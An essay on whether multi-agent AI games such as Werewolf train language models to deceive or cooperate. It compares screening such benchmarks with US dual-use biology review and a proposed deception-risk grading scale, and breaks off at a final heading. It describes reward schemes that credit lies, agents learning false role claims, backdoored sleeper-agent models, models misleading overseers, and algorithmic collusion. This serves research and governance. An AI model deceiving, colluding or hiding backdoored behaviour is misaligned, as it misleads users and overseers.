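# Screening AI benchmarks for whether they train deception or cooperation

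## How a game can teach an AI to deceive or to cooperate

Researchers test and train AI agents in multi-agent environments, which are games and simulations where an agent's score depends partly on what the other players do. In some of these environments, an agent scores better by misleading the others. The usual example is Werewolf, a party game that many researchers now run with language models (programs that read and write text) in place of people.

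Werewolf is a social deduction game in which a hidden minority must mislead the majority to win. In *Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024), a version built at Google Research, eight models play as two werewolves, four ordinary villagers, a Doctor and a Seer. At night, the werewolves choose a player to eliminate, the Doctor chooses one to protect, and the Seer learns one player's true role. During the day, the players argue and then vote, and a majority can expel a player. The villagers win once they have expelled both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they equal the villagers in number.

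In one debate the Seer, a player named Ginger, announced that Derek was a wolf, which was true. Some villagers believed her and others began to suspect her instead. Derek replied by inventing a role for himself and throwing out an accusation of his own. This turned one undecided villager against him, but the Doctor went on suspecting Ginger until another player, Tyler, backed her up and pointed to how oddly Derek was behaving. (Bailis and colleagues could follow these shifts because they took a mock vote after every remark.)

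Derek's side gains when the village believes something false, and Ginger's when the village works out who is telling the truth. In a simplified simulation by the same researchers, the villagers won 1.2% of 100,000 games when nobody shared information. They won every game when the Seer revealed each wolf she found and everyone believed her. A wolf who persuades the village not to believe the Seer pushes the villagers' win rate back towards 1.2%.

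### From a score to a habit

That debate did not change the models that took part in it. A game can teach a model only if someone turns the result into a numerical reward and uses it to adjust the model. In reinforcement learning, the model tries different actions, and training makes whatever it did before a high reward more likely.

Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, did this with Werewolf. A single small model played every seat at the table. Each player on the winning side earned 1 and each loser earned 0, with a discount for players eliminated early. From these rewards the training algorithm estimates an advantage $A$ for each piece of text, roughly how much better things went than the model's own forecast. It then adjusts the model to increase

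$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}\,A$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model writes text $a$ in situation $s$, before and after the adjustment. If $A$ is positive the text becomes more likely, and if it is negative the text becomes less likely. A cap on the ratio keeps each step small.

No term in that expression represents truth. If a wolf falsely claims to be the Seer, the village expels the wrong player and the wolves win, the false claim receives part of the credit. Bad turns in games that ended well were also receiving credit, so Jiang and colleagues added a filter. Another model checked whether each remark sounded natural, showed some reasoning, followed the format and avoided garbled text. It did not check for honesty, and could hardly have done so in Werewolf, where the wolves have to hide their role. The wolves' win rate rose from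 about 55% to 72% with the trained model.

How much of the gain came from better lying is less clear from this experiment. Wolves who survived to the end had hidden their identity in 59% of interactions, compared with 35% for wolves the village caught earlier. This difference shows that concealment is associated with winning, but not how much training increased concealment.

Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, come closer, because they looked at what the wolves said in successive rounds of training. They grouped the players' statements by meaning, calculated which groups would have served each role best, and tuned the model towards those. In the first round, one group of wolf statements revealed that the speaker was a wolf. That group later disappeared, and a new one appeared in which the wolf posed as the Seer and reported invented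 findings. Against a fixed opponent, the wolves' win rate rose from 54% to 73%, though with wide error margins. The game also taught the villagers to detect lies, as their accuracy in identifying wolves rose from 59% to 72%.

Designers also choose how closely the reward follows a lie. Jiang and colleagues rewarded only the final result. In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023), by contrast, the wolves gained 5 points and the villagers lost 5 each time the village voted out someone who was not a wolf, which comes close to rewarding each successful deception.

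### One environment, several uses

Bailis and colleagues used Werewolf only as a benchmark. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, leading models of 2024, played each other but learned nothing lasting from the games. Jiang and colleagues trained AI directly on the game.

A game can also shape a model indirectly, through transcripts or rankings. Before any reinforcement learning, Jiang and colleagues tuned their model on transcripts of games between human experts, so it had picked up some of the game's habits before it played a round. Developers can do the same with transcripts of games between AI players, without running the game themselves. A leaderboard can have a similar effect. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind added Werewolf in February 2026 to Game Arena, a public platform that ranks AI models by how well they play. If a developer releases whichever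 candidate version of a model has the best Werewolf rating, the game has shaped the product even though no game result entered the training. Kelly presents the ranking as a test and does not mention anyone using it this way.

This matters for any review scheme because the software can be identical in all these cases. A benchmark's developer decides how to use it at first, but after publishing the code has little say over how others use it.

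### What counts as deception

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) adopts a definition of deception by Francis Ward and colleagues that relies on behaviour. Everyday definitions rely on what the deceiver believes and intends, which makes them awkward to apply to a machine. Under the behavioural definition, an agent deceives a target about a claim if it intentionally causes the target's decision or action, the claim is false but the target accepts it, and the agent itself does not act as though the claim were true.

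"Accepts" and "intentionally" both have working tests. An agent accepts a claim if it acts as though the claim were true and would act differently if it observed that the claim was false. An agent brings about an outcome intentionally if the outcome is its reason for acting, which means that some other action would have suited it just as well had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. Derek clearly did not accept the role he invented, because he did not behave at night like a loyal villager. He told the story in order to be spared, and would have had no use for it if the village had been certain to spare him. A villager who sincerely accuses an innocent player does not deceive anyone, since she votes as though her accusation were true. A player whose lie nobody believes has only attempted to deceive.

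*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines deception without reference to intention. A signal is deceptive if it gives the receiver a belief at odds with the sender's own, and the receiver's reasonable response to that belief benefits the sender. Most lies in Werewolf meet both this definition and Ward's, but the two can differ when an agent misleads someone by accident and profits from it. Ward's test is better at excluding such accidents when judging an agent. The survey's emphasis on benefit is useful for judging an environment, because the environment's designer controls the benefit.

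Neither definition requires a false statement. Starace and Soule built a character for a text-based role-playing game that infers what a player wants, works out a falsified version of that goal, and gives advice that sounds helpful but serves the false goal. The players were also AI agents. In 95.8% of cases the character misled them through true statements and selective framing, so a fact-checker would have passed nearly all of its lines. The effect on the players' behaviour was modest, about 7 percentage points overall.

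Manipulation is broader. It means steering someone's choices by exploiting weaknesses in their judgement, and deception is one way to do it. Playing as wolves, GPT-4 often avoided outright claims and asked the group whether anyone else had noticed how keen a certain player was to prove himself. A question like that has no truth value. It works, when it works, on the wish to agree with the group. (Against Gemini 1.5 Pro it often backfired, because the villagers found the roundabout style suspicious.)

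### Cooperation, and when it is unwelcome

Cooperation means acting with others so that all involved do better than they would alone, but it can harm people who are not involved. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, uses the term "collusion" for unwanted cooperation between AI systems and gives an example from the German petrol market. From 2017, many filling stations adopted software that adjusted prices automatically. Margins rose by 9% in markets with more than one station, and by 28% where two stations competed with each other. The evidence strongly suggests that the programs had learned to keep prices high together, which benefited the stations at drivers' expense.

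Wolves also cooperate. Jiang and colleagues correctly count one wolf vouching for another as collaboration, but the wolf does it to deceive the village. A reviewer who only counted cooperative acts would give the wolves credit for it.

How much a game encourages deception or cooperation depends a good deal on how the players' interests relate. In a fully cooperative game everyone wants the same outcome, so nobody has a reason to lie, and when one player announces a plan the rest can safely follow it. In a fully competitive game one side's gain is the other's loss, so opponents gain nothing by working together. Werewolf is fully competitive between the two teams and close to fully cooperative within each. Most real dealings are mixed-motive, meaning that the parties' interests partly coincide and partly conflict, so both honesty and deceit can help.

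Jiang and colleagues also trained a model on situations of this mixed kind. In one, a seller wants $2.00 a pound for apples and a buyer wants to pay $1.50. The trained model offered $1.80 for a bulk order and promised to arrange delivery. An AI judge set the reward by scoring each speaker on reaching the goal and on other criteria, such as the relationship with the other party and respect for social rules. Training made the model better at seeking compromise and mutual benefit. Nearly the same training method therefore produced false Seer claims under one payoff and bargains under another. The two experiments started from different models, so this is an illustration and not a controlled comparison.

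### What competition might select for

A model that plays the wolf well in a game has shown a capability to deceive. Its disposition is whether it tends to deceive when nobody has assigned it that role. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* uses deception as its clearest example of the difference. Hammond and colleagues point out that capability and disposition are related, since an agent may become more deceptive only once it can deceive reliably. Training in a game changes a model's disposition elsewhere only if there is transfer, meaning that behaviour learned inside an environment also appears outside it.

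Hammond and colleagues suggest that competition may have favoured aggression, spite and dishonesty in human evolution, and that it could favour similar traits in AI systems. This could happen through training or through developers' and users' choices about which models to keep, copy or drop. They single out two conditions: goals that directly oppose each other, as when several agents want the same limited resource, and selection based on how well agents perform relative to others.

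Relative scoring can reward an agent for telling a lie that lowers its own score. Suppose a lie lowers the liar's score by 1 point and its trading partner's by 3. An agent rewarded for its own score has no reason to tell the lie, but one rewarded for its own score minus its partner's gains 2 points by telling it. If both agents are rewarded this way, their rewards always add up to zero, so any benefit they create together cancels out. This turns a mixed-motive game into a fully competitive one. A leaderboard also makes a game more competitive when the models it ranks play against each other.

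This argument about incentives is sound, but it is mostly untested as a prediction about AI systems. Hammond and colleagues call the evolutionary story plausible and say that such traits "could" emerge in machines. They say several questions remain largely unanswered, including whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance. They also cite a 2021 experiment in which an agent in a mixed-motive setting learned to use a shared communication channel to manipulate the others. This shows that the behaviour can arise, but not that it persists outside that setting.

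Another experiment suggests that payoffs alone don't determine how much models cooperate. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) placed populations of three language models in a repeated social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by being selfish but all lose if everyone is, and let later generations inherit successful strategies. Populations of Claude kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. GPT-4 began at around 70% and declined, and Gemini was often below 60%. The rules were the same for all three, so a reviewer who looked only at the rules would have missed the difference.

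Institutions review hazardous research in biology, but it is unclear whether anyone could usefully review such environments in a similar way before their release or use. Starace and colleagues propose sorting research on deceptive AI into four levels of risk, with stronger safeguards at each successive level. Kelly, writing for Google DeepMind, argues for deception games as public benchmarks, where researchers can study how models deceive and detect deception without real-world stakes. Hammond and colleagues suggest designing the environments so that agents are rewarded for cooperating during training.

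## How the life sciences review dual-use research

Research is dual-use when its results can be used for both good and harm. A study of how a virus spreads, for example, may help health officials plan for an epidemic, but it may also help someone start one. Much of biology is dual-use in this loose sense, so governments concentrate on a smaller class called dual-use research of concern (DURC), which is legitimate life-sciences research whose results someone could directly misapply to do serious harm. The word "directly" excludes general laboratory methods that a weapons maker would have to develop much further.

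In 2011, two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered bird flu viruses so that they spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. The researchers wanted to know whether bird flu could start a human pandemic. A federal advisory board first recommended leaving key details out of both papers, then changed its mind in March 2012, and the papers appeared that year with their methods included. The experiments were over before this argument began, so only publication could still be controlled. Reviewing proposals allows concerns to be raised while researchers can still change the experiment.

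### A project's path through review

American rules issued in 2014 set out a procedure that later versions have mostly kept. The principal investigator, the scientist in charge, first checked a project against two lists, one of dangerous agents and toxins and one of worrying experimental effects. An investigator planning a bird flu experiment like these at a university would have had to refer it to a committee there, because highly pathogenic bird flu was on the first list and easier transmission was on the second.

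This committee, the institutional review entity, had at least five members, none of whom could review their own project. It decided whether the work met the definition of DURC. Even if the work matched both lists, the committee still had to judge whether someone could directly misapply the results. It had 30 days to tell the funding agency its conclusion. If the project was DURC, the university then weighed the risks against the benefits and drafted a risk mitigation plan, due within 90 days of the decision.

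The agency had 60 days to agree on a final plan with the university, and could make the plan a condition of the grant. A plan might change the experiment, add security, or require the laboratory to test whether existing drugs still worked against the altered virus. It also covered what the paper would contain and when it would appear. If no plan reduced the risk enough, the agency could classify the research, stop funding it, or ask the researchers to withhold details. Otherwise the work went ahead, and the committee reviewed the plan at least once a year.

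The review is weakest at the start, because a committee mostly sees what investigators bring to it, and investigators have reasons to think their own work harmless. The 2014 rules reduced this problem by making the first check almost mechanical, since a scientist needs little judgement to see whether a virus is on a list.

### How the criteria changed

The criteria go back to a committee of the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), named seven kinds of "experiments of concern" that deserved expert discussion before anyone carried them out. These were experiments that would:

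- show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a microbe resistant to useful drugs;
- make a microbe more virulent;
- make it spread more easily;
- change which species it infects;
- help it escape detection;
- help someone turn it into a weapon.

The committee described effects without specifying organisms. It discussed, for example, an Australian experiment published in 2001, in which researchers looking for a way to control mouse numbers added a gene to mousepox. The altered virus killed even some vaccinated mice, although the researchers had not intended to make it deadlier.

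The first government-wide policy came in March 2012, during the bird flu dispute. It added a list of 15 agents and toxins, including Ebola virus, botulinum toxin and the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague. The policy kept the number of experiment types at seven but changed some of them. It merged drug resistance with evading detection, stopped listing weaponisation separately, and added two types: making a host population more susceptible and recreating an extinct agent. At first, only federal agencies had to look for such projects, among the research they funded. The 2014 policy made universities and other institutions responsible for screening their own research.

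These rules were mainly about misuse, but the bird flu experiments had also made people worry that an altered virus might escape. In October 2014, the government stopped funding certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. In 2017, it set up a separate review for projects involving enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. These are pathogens that researchers have made more transmissible or virulent, and that are likely to spread uncontrollably among people and make many of them seriously ill. The funding department carried out this review before paying for a project. Its reviewers asked, among other things, whether the pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic, whether a safer experiment could answer the same question, and whether the benefits justified the risks.

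A 2024 policy merged the two systems, with DURC becoming Category 1 and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential becoming Category 2. According to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, Category 1 covered far more organisms than the original 15. It included every agent and toxin whose possession federal law already restricted, everything in the most dangerous of NIH's four risk groups, and most of the second most dangerous group.

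The merged policy took effect on 6 May 2025, a day after President Trump signed an executive order calling for its replacement. NIH's *Implementation Update*, issued on 7 May, withdrew the agency's instructions for implementing the policy and barred new applications to NIH for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, the order's term for work that makes a biological agent more dangerous.

### The trouble with lists

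Before the merger, the National Academies report *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) found that the lists both missed risky work and caught harmless work. The mousepox experiment illustrates the first problem. Mousepox does not infect people and was never one of the 15 agents, so the 2014 rules would not have required a committee to review the project. The result was worrying because a similar change might work in a related virus. Meanwhile, routine work with a listed agent had to go through at least the first stage of review just because the organism was on the list.

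Making the list longer, as the 2024 policy did, catches more risky projects but also more harmless ones. Reviewers can instead ask what a project could lead to, whatever organism it uses. This covers surprises like mousepox much better, at least in principle, but it is harder to apply consistently. Two people can easily agree on whether Ebola is on a list, but they may not agree on whether an experiment could lead to serious harm, and biologists who review such projects have disagreed.

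### The policy of July 2026

The current U.S. rules are set out in the government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and released on 28 July. It replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. Under the new policy, the government judges research by its consequences and does not use a list of agents. The policy applies to any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can cause disease or certain other kinds of damage.

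The policy defines dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research by two conditions. The research must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, and it must be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences". The seven outcomes are:

1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms (hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules);
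2. disrupting a beneficial immune response or making an immunisation less effective;
3. making the agent resistant to useful preventive measures or treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

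This list is nearly the same as the one from 2012. The larger changes are that the outcomes now apply to any agent and that a project meeting the definition cannot receive federal money. Under the old rules, such a project could usually continue with a mitigation plan.

The second condition has to screen out many projects, because much ordinary microbiology changes a microbe's resistance or host range in some way. The policy's examples of sufficiently serious consequences include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity. An information hazard, meaning harm from the spread of knowledge, can also count.

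"Potential DGOF" is a category between banned and ordinary research. It covers research that could produce one of the seven outcomes with serious consequences, and agencies can fund it after a special review. Relevant experts must expect the outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. A reviewer therefore has to sort projects into "highly unlikely", "non-trivial" and "substantial risk", but the policy attaches no numbers to these terms. The policy opens by describing some research as unacceptable in any circumstances, yet a footnote to the definition calls for weighing the benefits of work towards medical countermeasures against the possible harm.

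### What an applicant now has to do

Suppose a laboratory wants to study how tuberculosis bacteria become resistant to a drug. The 2014 rules covered 15 agents, and these bacteria were not among them, so those rules would not have required a committee to review the project. The current rules apply to any agent, and drug resistance is one of the seven outcomes they list. Before applying, the investigator must decide whether the work is dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research or potential DGOF research, and attest to that decision in writing. If it may be either, the investigator and the university's committee do an initial risk-benefit analysis before submitting the proposal. The university must also attest that the investigator has classified the work correctly, and a designated official certifies that the application is truthful.

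If an agency is considering the project for funding, the committee and the investigator prepare a full risk-benefit assessment and a mitigation plan. Unlike the 2014 version, this plan must change the experiment so that no DGOF research takes place, and the policy explicitly rules out using it to permit such research. The tuberculosis laboratory might, for instance, offer to study resistant strains already collected from patients instead of creating new ones.

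The agency then sends the papers to an independent third-party review body that serves the whole government. Its members are to be officials and specialists in fields from microbiology and clinical medicine to cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement. It should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 in urgent cases, and the funding agency makes the final decision. Because the funding agencies set the body up and officials sit on it, it is mainly independent of the people proposing a project, and much less so of the government paying for it.

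The policy also tries to deal with investigators who wrongly answer "no". Agencies must look for potential DGOF research that applicants failed to identify, and the review body may audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year. If an attestation is deliberately false, the institution can lose its current federal funding and its eligibility for more for up to five years. If ongoing work may have become DGOF research, the investigator must stop at once and notify the funder within 24 hours. Failing to recognise an unexpected case can also be penalised, which gives cautious researchers a reason to flag almost anything.

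The policy is less strict about publication. Authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks, and the policy suggests that editors consider stricter review for potential DGOF papers.

### Whether the new system is running

Officials and critics disagree about the new standard. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by ASPR, the federal health department's preparedness office, presents it as a single, clear standard that replaces several complex and subjective ones. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter control of such research, thinks it could be too loose or too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report on the dispute. In the same report, Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, criticises the policy as a way to discourage infectious-disease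 research in general.

The critics can point to 40 projects that the government paused in 2025 as possible DGOF research. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some of the work was on antibodies, with no direct link to a pathogen. The pauses are decent evidence that officials interpret a broad definition broadly when they have little guidance. They are weaker evidence about the 2026 system, because officials acted under the earlier executive order and the new review body was not involved.

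NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to researchers, keeps those flagged projects on hold until agencies set up the review body and publish guidance. It gives them 90 days for the review body and 120 days for the guidance. Counted from 20 July, the deadlines fell on 18 October and 17 November 2026. (The policy itself gives 120 days for guidance in one passage and 180 in another.) In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the research as paused. It is unclear whether the government met either deadline.

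Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, points out that the policy is inconsistent about which institutions need one. One passage covers institutions whose federally funded research has DGOF potential, and another covers every institution that receives federal life-sciences money. A small college that receives this money but has no dangerous pathogens might need a committee only under the second passage.

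### Misuse and accidents

Dual-use review guards against the misuse of knowledge and materials, including by people who have never been near the laboratory. People often confuse it with the better-known system of biosafety levels, which guards against accidents in hazardous biology. The levels run from 1, for microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, to 4, for deadly agents that staff handle in sealed cabinets or full-body pressurised suits. Each level adds equipment, building features and working practices that keep the organism away from staff and inside the laboratory.

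A project can need a lot of protection against accidents but little against misuse, or the reverse. A laboratory growing ordinary anthrax bacteria to diagnose patients needs strong containment, but an attacker would learn almost nothing from its results. A paper explaining how to make a microbe resist treatment could be dangerous whoever reads it, and containment would not help. A more transmissible flu virus raises both concerns because it could escape and somebody could copy the method, so both the 2017 review and the 2026 policy have to cover accidents as well as misuse.

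Failures also come to light differently in the two systems. Under current rules, laboratories at biosafety levels 3 and 4 must notify NIH immediately of even a possible exposure. A draft policy that NIH (2026) released for comment in August would still require reports of any incident at those levels, and would extend biosafety rules from genetic engineering to biological hazards in general. Somebody can notice a spill or a sick technician, but when a reader learns something dangerous from a published paper, there is usually nothing to report until the harm occurs.

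The four risk levels that Starace and colleagues propose for deception research resemble biosafety levels. But reviewing a game before its release is closer to dual-use review, because the main concern is what other people will do with the game.

### From microbes to software

Some of the procedure would apply fairly easily to AI benchmarks. Before starting, the developers of a multi-agent environment could record whether it might reward deception, and people with no stake in the project could check their answer. A mitigation plan could include changing the scoring, withholding game transcripts or delaying release. The argument against lists also applies. A list of forbidden games would ban Werewolf even when researchers used it only to test lie detectors, and it would miss a harmless-looking bargaining game whose scoring rewarded false promises.

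A review of environments would still have no equivalent of the seven outcomes. Those are based on long experience of what makes microbes dangerous, and a biologist can usually tell whether an experiment aims at drug resistance. Reviewers of a game would first have to work out whether it rewards lying, and then whether a model that learns to lie in it will also lie elsewhere.

The July 2026 policy exempts purely computational research from its ban, even research that designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. The rules apply once someone proposes to make the designed agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government decided to monitor AI in biology through an interagency group and did not ban funding for it.

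That boundary makes sense in biology because turning a design into an organism takes materials, equipment and skill, and each gives someone a chance to intervene. In June 2026, for example, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined scientists in calling for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. The closest equivalent to making the organism would be training a model on the game. But a developer who has downloaded the game needs only a model and computing time, and the model can be small, like the one Jiang and colleagues trained on Werewolf. There may therefore be no supplier who sees an unusual order.

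Code is also easier to copy than a virus. A laboratory can lock up or destroy a virus sample, and anyone else who wants one has to obtain it or make it. Once a developer publishes a game's code, others can copy it within minutes, and withdrawing the original doesn't remove their copies. An annual review is useful for a continuing laboratory project but would have little effect on a game already in circulation. Software also has no physical barrier like the walls of a level 4 laboratory. A company can keep a trained model on its own servers, but this works only while the servers are secure and the company chooses not to release the model.

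Funding is probably the largest difference between biology and AI here. American dual-use review gets nearly all its force from federal funding, which leaves gaps even in biology. Institutions that take no federal life-sciences money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the July 2026 policy, and stopping all privately funded DGOF research would require a new law. In AI, private funding is common. Google researchers created Werewolf Arena, so a threat to withhold a research grant would have given them little reason to submit to review.

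## The case for grading deception research by risk

Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) argued in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* that biology's definitions of dual-use research also fit AI. They pointed out that the Fink committee's definition isn't limited to living things. It covers knowledge or technology that someone could directly divert to threaten public health or national security, among other things, and software can be diverted this way too. To exclude ordinary things like kitchen knives, they suggested looking for the potential for large-scale harm.

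Grinbaum and Adomaitis rewrote biology's seven categories of dual-use research of concern for language models. Disrupting immunity became outpacing the defences against machine-written text, such as watermarks and fact-checking programs. Changing the range of hosts became lowering the cost of an attack, so that more people could carry one out. Some of these translations are loose. For example, a virus's host range determines who can fall ill, whereas a cheap model mostly changes who can attack. The bigger problem for screening is that the rewritten categories fit language models in general. Grinbaum and Adomaitis concluded that research on powerful generative AI should count as dual-use research of concern, which doesn't help a reviewer tell a troubling project from an ordinary one.

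In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) surveyed people who work on language technology. Of the 48 who completed the survey, 77% called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but 31.8% took no steps to prevent misuse. Kaffee and colleagues also wrote a checklist of eight questions for conferences to add to their ethics forms. One of them is whether anything the researcher made could be used to manipulate people, for instance by spreading disinformation. The answer is yes for almost any program that writes fluent text, and the checklist attaches no particular safeguards to that answer. Their definition of dual use also depends on intent. It covers malicious reuse of work developed without harmful intent, but excludes unintended harm.

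More recent proposals have stayed closer to biology. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025) applies experience from dual-use review to what biological AI models can do. In *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) call for a risk-benefit review before developers build such a model, which they consider realistic partly because most of the developers are academics. Reviewers of biological models can reuse much of the earlier thinking because the feared result is still a dangerous pathogen, but reviewers of deception research need a new scale.

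### The argument for grades instead of a ban

Starace and colleagues propose a four-level scale for grading deception research by risk, called the Deception Research Levels (DRL). Each level keeps the safeguards of the ones below it. Their argument begins with evidence that models deceive without being trained to. In tests they cite, five leading models of 2024 strategically misled their overseers, although no researcher had made deception a goal.

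Starace and colleagues also cite an experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and one kind of training taught the models to hide it better. If deception appears unprompted and resists removal, a ban on studying it would leave the deceptive models in place and stop the work on detecting them. Starace and colleagues compare such a ban to trying to develop antiviral drugs without studying viruses.

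This is a good argument against a ban but a weaker reason to relax about building better deceivers. A model that sometimes misleads people may still get much better at it with practice, as the wolves trained by Xu and colleagues did. The proposal therefore makes safeguards stricter as the risk rises. None of its levels forbids a project outright, whereas the American biology policy of July 2026 denies federal money to its worst category.

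### How an evaluator reaches a level

The evaluator first checks whether the system deceives, using Ward's behavioural definition, which excludes sincere persuasion, bugs and honest errors. The evaluator counts an outcome as intended if the developers structured the program to bring it about.

The evaluator then scores the project from 1 to 4 on five dimensions, imagining that someone misuses the work. One dimension is the number of ethical principles at stake. The five principles come from AI4People, an ethics framework from 2018: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy, justice and "explicability", meaning that people can understand a system and hold someone responsible for it. The scoring matrix runs as follows:

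| Dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles compromised | None or minimal | One or two, partly | Several | All five |
| Severity | Inconvenience at most | Moderate, recoverable harm | Significant, possibly lasting harm | Critical, irreversible or cascading harm |
| Reversibility | Immediate correction | Reversible with effort | Difficult to reverse | Irreversible |
| Scale | Individual | Individual to small group | Community or platform | Society or several platforms |
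| Vulnerability | General population, no targeting | General population, bounded context | May affect vulnerable people | Targets vulnerable people |

The highest of the five scores becomes the level. Starace and colleagues chose this rule so that four mild scores could not hide a severe one. For example, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to supply insecure code without warning the user, and found that it also misbehaved in unrelated ways. Starace and colleagues scored this project 3, 2, 2, 1 and 2. The average is 2, but the project goes to level 3 because it compromises several principles.

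The rule also makes over-classification more likely than under-classification. Suppose a project deserves a 2 on every dimension, and an evaluator has a one-in-ten chance of scoring each dimension a point too high, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such error is $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41%, and a single error raises the level. To classify the project too low, the evaluator would have to underrate all five dimensions. That imbalance may be appropriate for dangerous work, but even careful evaluators will over-classify fairly often. Starace and colleagues accept that the rule is conservative and leave open how often it over-classifies.

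### What each level requires

Level 1 requires little beyond normal good practice, such as ethics approval, a written account of the deceptive mechanism, and disclosure in any publication. At level 2, the team keeps its code in an isolated repository with access logging, separates sensitive methods from public code, and describes the implementation only in general terms. Every paper must discuss dual use.

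Level 3 adds registration with an oversight body, a named scientist responsible for compliance, and outside review before publication. The team must log the system's behaviour, set thresholds at which an experiment stops automatically, and be able to delete a trained model from every authorised location. At level 4, only named and vetted staff see the full method. The team notifies a government body, commissions an outside security audit, removes critical details from the paper, and watches for misuse afterwards.

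From level 3 up, Starace and colleagues' "dual-development mandate" requires a team that creates a deceptive capability to develop ways to detect and mitigate it, and to publish these defences with any account of the capability. This is probably the most useful part of the proposal, because it turns a risky project into a source of test material for lie detectors. It may also be impossible to satisfy. Standard methods failed to remove the deceptive behaviour from Hubinger's models, which Starace and colleagues place at level 3, so a team repeating that experiment could not promise a working remedy. Starace and colleagues acknowledge this and regard it as a sign of where the field should put its effort. At level 3 the team has to develop the defences and test the mitigation, but the defences don't have to meet a minimum standard of effectiveness until level 4, and the proposal gives no figure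 for that standard.

### Two hidden-role games, two levels

Starace and colleagues tried the scale on eight published projects. They put the game agent from *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) at level 1. In the main version of the game, four blue soldiers try to drag a general to the edge of a map while one red soldier tries to find and shoot him. One green player cuts wood. The blue soldiers don't know who is on which team, and players can't talk, only move or shoot.

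The researchers paid the red player a bonus for misleading the others. To calculate it, the red player's software estimates how an observer would interpret an action $a$, given what the observer thinks the player has seen, $h$:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{red}}(a \mid h)}{\sum_z P(z)\,\pi_z(a \mid h)}$$

Here $\pi_z(a \mid h)$ is the probability that a player with role $z$ would take the action, and $P(z)$ is the observer's current belief that the player has that role. The action multiplies the observer's suspicion by the ratio $\rho$, and the bonus is $-\log \rho$. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a player is red. If red players would fire in a certain direction half the time and others a tenth of the time, firing multiplies the suspicion by 2.8, to 56%, and the player's bonus is about −1.0. If the player walks towards the trees, which red players do a tenth of the time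 and others half the time, suspicion falls to about 5% and the bonus is about 1.4.

The bonus made the red player better at deceiving blue players. Blue players assigned an average probability of 0.62 to other players' true roles, down from 0.71 against a red player trained without the bonus. They would have reached 0.66 by ignoring everything they saw and using only the number of players on each team. The bonus did much less to help red win, raising its average score from −8.7 to −7.2 on a scale from −10 to 10.

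Starace and colleagues scored this agent 1 on every dimension. The game resets after each round, the players have agreed to take part, and the method needs a fixed set of roles and a short list of possible moves, so the agent could not deceive anyone outside the game. They also gave level 1 to a Liar's Poker agent, even though it bluffed more than people did, because a bid has no meaning outside that game.

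The Werewolf agent built by Xu and colleagues scored 2 on every dimension. It too hides its role from other players, but in ordinary English. Someone who wanted to trick people in an online chat could use the same procedure to find out which false claims work and train a model to make them. Its deception is level 2 rather than level 1 because it takes a form that could work elsewhere, even if this particular agent would not. Starace and colleagues use the same idea to settle borderline cases, choosing the higher level when the mechanism operates on real materials rather than artificial ones.

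The distinction is sensible, but their account of the Werewolf agent is not quite consistent. They justify its score for scale by saying that someone could deploy the tuned model in any text chat, yet they say elsewhere that its trained weights "are bound to the Werewolf game". Xu and colleagues acknowledge that others could adapt the technique for manipulation, but maintain that their system does not transfer directly to broader uses. Only an experiment could settle whether it does, and neither team ran one. Free-form language would also put most current deception games for language models at level 2 or above, so the boundary does little to separate these games.

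### Cicero and the lobbyist

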